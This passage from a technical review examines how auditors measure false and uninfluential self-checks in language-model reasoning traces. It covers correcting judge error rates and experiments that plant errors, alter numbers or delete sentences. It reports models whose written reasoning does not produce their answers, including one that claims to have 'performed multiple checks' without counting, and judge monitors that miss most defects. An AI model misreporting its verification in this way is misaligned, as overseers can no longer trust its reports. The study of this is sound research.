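Agreement between models does not prove accuracy either. Two models can share a weakness, which may be why four models got the same 26 LeanPRM proofs wrong. Kim's team also labelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps, but did not report κ, which corrects for chance agreement. That correction can make a large difference. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 matched human labels of the graders' workflow in 73 of 100 cases, which gives a κ of only about 0.45.

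### Correcting a rate for judge error

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can use simple algebra to remove the average effect of those errors from a reported rate. The calculation uses the flagged share (the proportion of all checks that the judge calls false), the detection rate (the proportion of truly false checks that it flags), and the false-flag rate (the proportion of sound checks that it flags).

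Every flag falls on either a false check or a sound one, so

flagged share = detection rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Statisticians have used the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates from a calibration set (a sample with known labels).

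Suppose a judge flags 15% of all checks, and is known to flag 90% of false checks and 10% of correct ones. The true rate of false checks is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.0625, or 6.25%, less than half the rate the judge reported. Out of 1,600 checks, 100 would be false, and the judge would flag 90 of those along with 150 of the 1,500 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
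| False checks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound checks | 150 | 1,350 | 1,500 |
| Total | 240 | 1,360 | 1,600 |

Of the 240 flags, 150 (62.5%) are mistaken, because sound checks outnumber false ones by fifteen to one. The judge's error rates are assumed but plausible, since GPT-5 rejected 79% of wrong steps and 6% of right ones on Hard2Verify. The correction can't identify which flags are mistaken, so someone still has to review all 240 to find the 90 real ones.

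### When the correction fails

The formula breaks down if the judge is no better than guessing, because the detection rate then equals the false-flag rate and the denominator is zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the detection rate must exceed the false-flag rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, so a judge that barely meets this requirement is of little use. If the false-flag rate is 10%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.25 points when the detection rate is 90% and by 5 points when it is 30%.

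*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the result is negative whenever the flagged share is below the false-flag rate. If the judge above had flagged 8% of checks, the formula would give −2.5%. That could mean that false checks are very rare, or that the judge makes fewer false flags on these traces than on the calibration set.

Even a plausible result may be very uncertain. If the auditor estimated the false-flag rate of 10% from 200 sound checks, the actual false-flag rate could easily be from 6% to 14%. The formula gives a true rate of false checks of about 11% at the low end of that range and about 1% at the high end. When false checks are rare, it is therefore worth devoting much of the calibration effort to sound ones.

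The annotator's measured error rates must also hold for the traces under audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On the calibration set, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and varied them to calculate confidence intervals. But the calibration set contained no pairs in which both comments were written by people, and the study acknowledges that it did not test whether the rates hold for such pairs.

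The results of Sun and colleagues give reason to doubt that a judge's error rates in an audit of checks transfer from one set of traces to another. If the judge detects a smaller share of false checks in traces that end in the right answer, a detection rate measured on failed traces will be too high for successful ones, and the corrected rate of false checks in successful traces will be too low. The auditor should measure the judge's error rates and apply the correction separately for the two groups.

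The formula also requires both rates to be measured on the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that monitor agents handling transactions. The judge recognised about a fifth of the known defect patterns, but the flagged share was measured per conversation turn, so the formula needs a detection rate per turn as well. An auditor would make the same mistake by combining a detection rate per trace with a flagged share per check.

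In one deployment from that study, the judge flagged nothing, and the study concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. This holds if the detection rate is unknown. If it were known to be 20% per check, 100 checks with no flags would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%, but 10,000 checks with no flags would limit it to about 0.15%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method, PPI++, that avoids the division. People label a random sample of the checks under audit, and the judge's flags adjust the result:

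estimate = rate found by people in the sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

Analysts choose the weight λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. For example, people might find 26 false checks in a sample of 400, or 6.5%, while the judge flags 14% of the sample and 15% of all checks. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 6.5% plus half the one-point difference between the judge's two rates, or 7%. If the judge is useless, λ should be near zero, and the estimate is then close to the human rate.

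## Changing the trace to see whether a check matters

A label can record what a check contains and whether its verdict is right, but not whether the check affected the answer. In case D of the pen problem, for example, the model might have answered 336 without its check. To find out, some researchers plant an error in the trace and record how the model reacts, and others alter or delete steps the model wrote itself.

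### False checks and checks without influence

Whether a check is false and whether it influences the answer are separate questions, and the pen problem has examples of all four combinations.

| | Changes the answer | Leaves the answer as it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound check** | The model finds 240 + 96 = 336 and replaces 326 with 336 | Case D, if the model had already settled on 336 |
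| **False check** | The model takes 4 × 24 as 86, rejects 336 and answers 326 | Case E: the model writes 336 / 24 = 15 and still answers 336 |

A check isn't false just because it has no influence on the answer. A sound check of a correct result should leave the result unchanged, so most sound checks of correct work will look useless by this standard. A false check that has no influence doesn't harm the answer, but it can still mislead a reader.

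It is harder to tell whether a false pass mattered. In case B, the model would have answered 326 even without the check, but the pass may still have influenced the trace by stopping the model from looking again and finding the slip. A test that makes the model answer immediately after the check can't detect that kind of influence.

### Planting an error

When researchers plant an error in a trace, they have ground truth for which step is wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write partial solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH500, each ending with one miscalculation. They put each partial solution at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

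In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continued from this error and calculated that she sells 10 eggs for $20. But in the answer after its reasoning, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the change.

This silent correction was the most common outcome for the DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K, occurring in 55% to 78% of problems. They corrected the error openly, within the reasoning, in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH500 problems, and silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

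The researchers compared only the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer with the truth, so none of these figures is a rate of false checks. A trace that carries the error to the end may contain a false pass or no check at all. One published example contains a false pass: when the researchers added the word "Wait" to the ducks trace, the model wrote that the result didn't seem right, went over it again with the same 6 eggs, and confirmed $20. Its final answer was still $18, so anyone who inferred the check's verdict from that answer would wrongly conclude that the check had caught the error.

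Phan and colleagues take silent correction as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again while writing its answer, so the error disappears without the model detecting it. The researchers tested this by hiding the question from the model, and silent correction persisted. But the planted text still contained the 3 and the 4, and in the published example the model added them again. On either explanation, the written reasoning didn't determine the answer.

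### Planted errors and natural ones

When the same models made their own mistakes, silent correction was rare. It occurred in at most 1.9% of all traces, but most traces had nothing to correct. Traces whose reasoning ended in a wrong result are a fairer comparison, and the models silently corrected between 0% and 11% of those, depending on the model and the problem set. This is still far below the 55% or more of planted errors that the DeepSeek-R1 models silently corrected on GSM8K.

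The likely reason is that the planted errors are too easy. A model that can solve Olympiad problems would seldom write 3 + 4 = 6 itself, so it has little trouble getting the sum right the next time. It may well repeat its own mistakes, because it is prone to them. Similarly, adding "Wait" raised accuracy for all four models after a planted error, whereas in the *EDGE-GRPO* experiment described earlier, most models corrected fewer than 5% of their own wrong answers after such a prompt. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, a detection rate measured on planted errors is probably too high to use in an audit of natural traces.

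Phan and colleagues also made a model's checks stricter by changing its activations. They averaged the activations from runs with a silent correction, subtracted the average for ordinary runs, and added the difference to the model's activations as it worked. In one test, the 32-billion-parameter model had to find the error in a solution that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. Without the change, it rechecked the sum, wrote 9 + 20 = 30 and confirmed the answer, so a faulty check led to a false pass. With the change, it got 29 and rejected the solution. On ProcessBench, the method improved error detection by about 5%, but it also made some models, including Qwen3-4B, reject more sound solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general tendency to reject solutions.

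### When a wrong number agrees with itself

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) planted errors in solutions to much simpler problems to study why models miss them. Each problem involved adding two single-digit numbers. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and two of them from the Qwen2.5 family, read a short solution and completed a sentence saying whether it was valid. A model earned credit only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted an otherwise identical correct one, so random guessing would score 25%.

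| Solution to "5 apples and 8 more" | Accuracy, from worst model to best |
|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | 61% to 99% |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | 59% to 99% |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | 3% to 41% |

The models mostly noticed an error when the two totals disagreed and missed it when the same wrong total appeared twice. Yet all four produced the right total every time when given the equation up to the equals sign. The contrast was greatest for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the highest score in the first two rows and the lowest in the third.

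The researchers traced this to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text. These heads are in the middle layers and respond when the digits of the two totals match. The correct sum can usually be read from the model's activations only in later layers, after the comparison. The exception is Phi-3-Mini, whose middle layers already contain some information about the sum. It was also the best of the four models at catching the repeated error. When the researchers copied activations from a late layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B into an early one, its accuracy on repeated errors rose from 12% to about 93%. The same change helped Llama-3.2-3B much less.

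Case B also repeats a wrong number, since the trace gives 326 as the result and again in the check. A model that only compares the two will pass it. These models gave one-word verdicts, though, and a reasoning model that writes out 4 × 24 is more likely to find 96. The finding applies most directly to checks with little or no working, and newer, larger models may not have this weakness.

### Changing the numbers before a check

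*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* tests whether a model uses a correct check it has already written. The researchers make small random changes to the numbers in the steps before the check, leave the check unchanged, and then add "The final result is" to make the model answer immediately. The model should still give the original answer if it uses the check, but will probably follow the altered steps to a different answer if it ignores the check.

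The paper combines this test with a second one in a True-Thinking Score. Let *C* be the steps before the step *s* under study, *C′* and *s′* the versions with altered numbers, and *P* the probability the model gives to its original final answer:

necessity effect = *P*(with *C* and *s*) − *P*(with *C* and *s′*)

sufficiency effect = *P*(with *C′* and *s*) − *P*(with *C′* and *s′*)

score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

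The table shows why the score must include both effects. It gives invented probabilities of the answer 336 in case D for two models, one that uses the check 408 − 72 = 336 and one that ignores it.

| | Uses the check | Ignores the check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything intact | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Check altered | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Both altered | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Necessity effect | 0.02 | 0.01 |
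| Sufficiency effect | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Score | 0.385 | 0.01 |

Altering only the check makes it look useless in both columns, because 14 × 24 = 336 still supports the answer. The main objection to tests that change one step at a time is that a good check is usually redundant, so changing it has little effect when the other steps are intact. Altering the earlier steps as well shows the difference between the two models.

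The paper applied the score to distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and to Nemotron-1.5B. For the 7B model on AIME problems, the average step scored about 0.03, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. The 2.3% figure is of little use for judging checks, because a fully redundant check has a necessity effect of zero and so can't score above 0.5, however much the model relies on it.

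The paper also reports that about 12% of self-checks in the 7B model and 21% in Nemotron scored below 0.005, which is practically no influence. When the researchers altered the steps before such checks, the model always switched to a wrong answer, even where the check held enough information to prevent it. This is less surprising because these checks were selected for their low scores. The remaining 88% and 79% had more influence, but that group could include checks scoring as low as 0.006.

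The score does not show whether a check is correct. It ignores the direction of the effect, so a false alarm that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as a check that leads it to a right one. The check in the right-hand column of the table is a correct pass but scores 0.01.

The edited traces are also unlike anything the model would write. Altering every earlier step leaves one check that contradicts all of them, and a model that follows the altered steps in this case may still use its checks in ordinary traces. The researchers also ask for the answer immediately, so the model has no chance to identify the contradiction and reason through it.

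The researchers also used activations to push models towards using the correct checks they had ignored. At best, this restored the right answer in about 51% of cases. Part of that may be chance, because in a related test meant to make models disregard an altered step, adding random activations of the same size turned 21% to 77% of the wrong answers into right ones.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids the problem of unnatural text by editing a model's internal features instead. It looks at features active both in the model's written reasoning and when it predicts its answer. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, and keeping only them largely restored it. This suggests that the reasoning and the answer share concepts that matter, but it doesn't show whether any particular check mattered.

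### Deleting one sentence at a time

Tests that change activations or read probabilities need access to the model's internals. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a method that needs only the text of the replies. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on six tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, solving GSM8K mathematics problems, sorting news by topic, and answering medical, commonsense and science questions.

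They split each answer into sentences, removed one at a time, and asked the model the question again with the remaining sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that recovered the original answer when the model saw only that sentence and the question.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
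|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The figures only weakly support Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely because of their training with reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 can see the review in every test and hardly needs reasoning to tell whether it is positive, so its high sufficiency is weak evidence about the sentence shown with the review.

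o4-mini's result is stranger. The sentiment task has two possible answers, so even a coin toss would recover the original answer about half the time, yet o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that many replies were blank or unreadable and counted as changed answers, which would also inflate necessity. Something similar did happen with Claude Opus on the news task. An early version of the program that extracts answers misread its replies, and fixing the program cut necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

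The paper addresses the objection that redundant steps look useless. It argues that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*. The paper infers that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But the formula sets an upper limit on *k*, so 0.1% means at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough to produce it. In the pen problem, 14 × 24 = 336 and 408 − 72 = 336 are two routes to the same number. Deleting either leaves the other, so both have a necessity of zero.

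The study also removes sentences whether or not they check anything, so it gives no separate figure for checks. In another test, the models judged whether reasoning with a planted arithmetic error was correct. Across 11 models, those whose sentences seemed to matter more did somewhat better, but the correlation of 0.44 was too weak to rule out chance.

### Answers that the written reasoning does not produce

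An auditor can sometimes tell without an experiment that a trace didn't produce its answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a string. Most models counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items. The researchers then classified stored reasoning traces with the help of a language model, including all 697 in their sample that led to a wrong answer. In 434 of these (62%), the model's answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning.

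Some of the 434 traces were cut short, some contradicted their own answers, and some described counting but contained none, so that figure is not a rate of unperformed checks. This table groups the failures in all 697 traces, and its last column gives the kind of false check each group might contain.

| What the trace does | Traces | Possible false check |
|---|---|---|
| Names a number before counting, then confirms it with every check | 57 | False pass |
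| Describes a method but shows no work | 47 | Unperformed check, if it claims to have checked |
| Counts a list the model wrote itself instead of the original items | 247 | False pass, if this is a recount |
| Counts in groups or uses a formula, but gets a quantity wrong | 151 | Faulty check, if this is a recount |
| Recounts until the token limit, or never delivers the number | 195 | Often a check without a verdict |

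The clearest example of a claimed check that was not performed comes from a model asked to count 37 items. It wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but it gave the count as 36 and showed no counting. The claim is also a false pass, like case A. The checks in the first row of the table may contain working, but they all produce the number the model started with. Agreement between two methods is poor evidence if the model already had an answer for them to match.

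Correct answers can lack visible support too. Of 80 correct answers for strings beyond a model's usual limit, 30 came with no completed count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. In six open models, the researchers could also read an approximate count from the activations, and in the early layers it was often exact. A model can therefore represent a count that it never worked out in writing. The label "unperformed check" means only that the record doesn't show the check, and some of these records were themselves summaries.

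Written rechecking did clearly matter in another of Dai and Fan's experiments, where a model had to track objects as they swapped places. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different sequence of swaps, but left the text unchanged. When the model had to answer immediately, its answers often shifted towards those for the other sequence. When it could reason first, it went back through the written list of swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.
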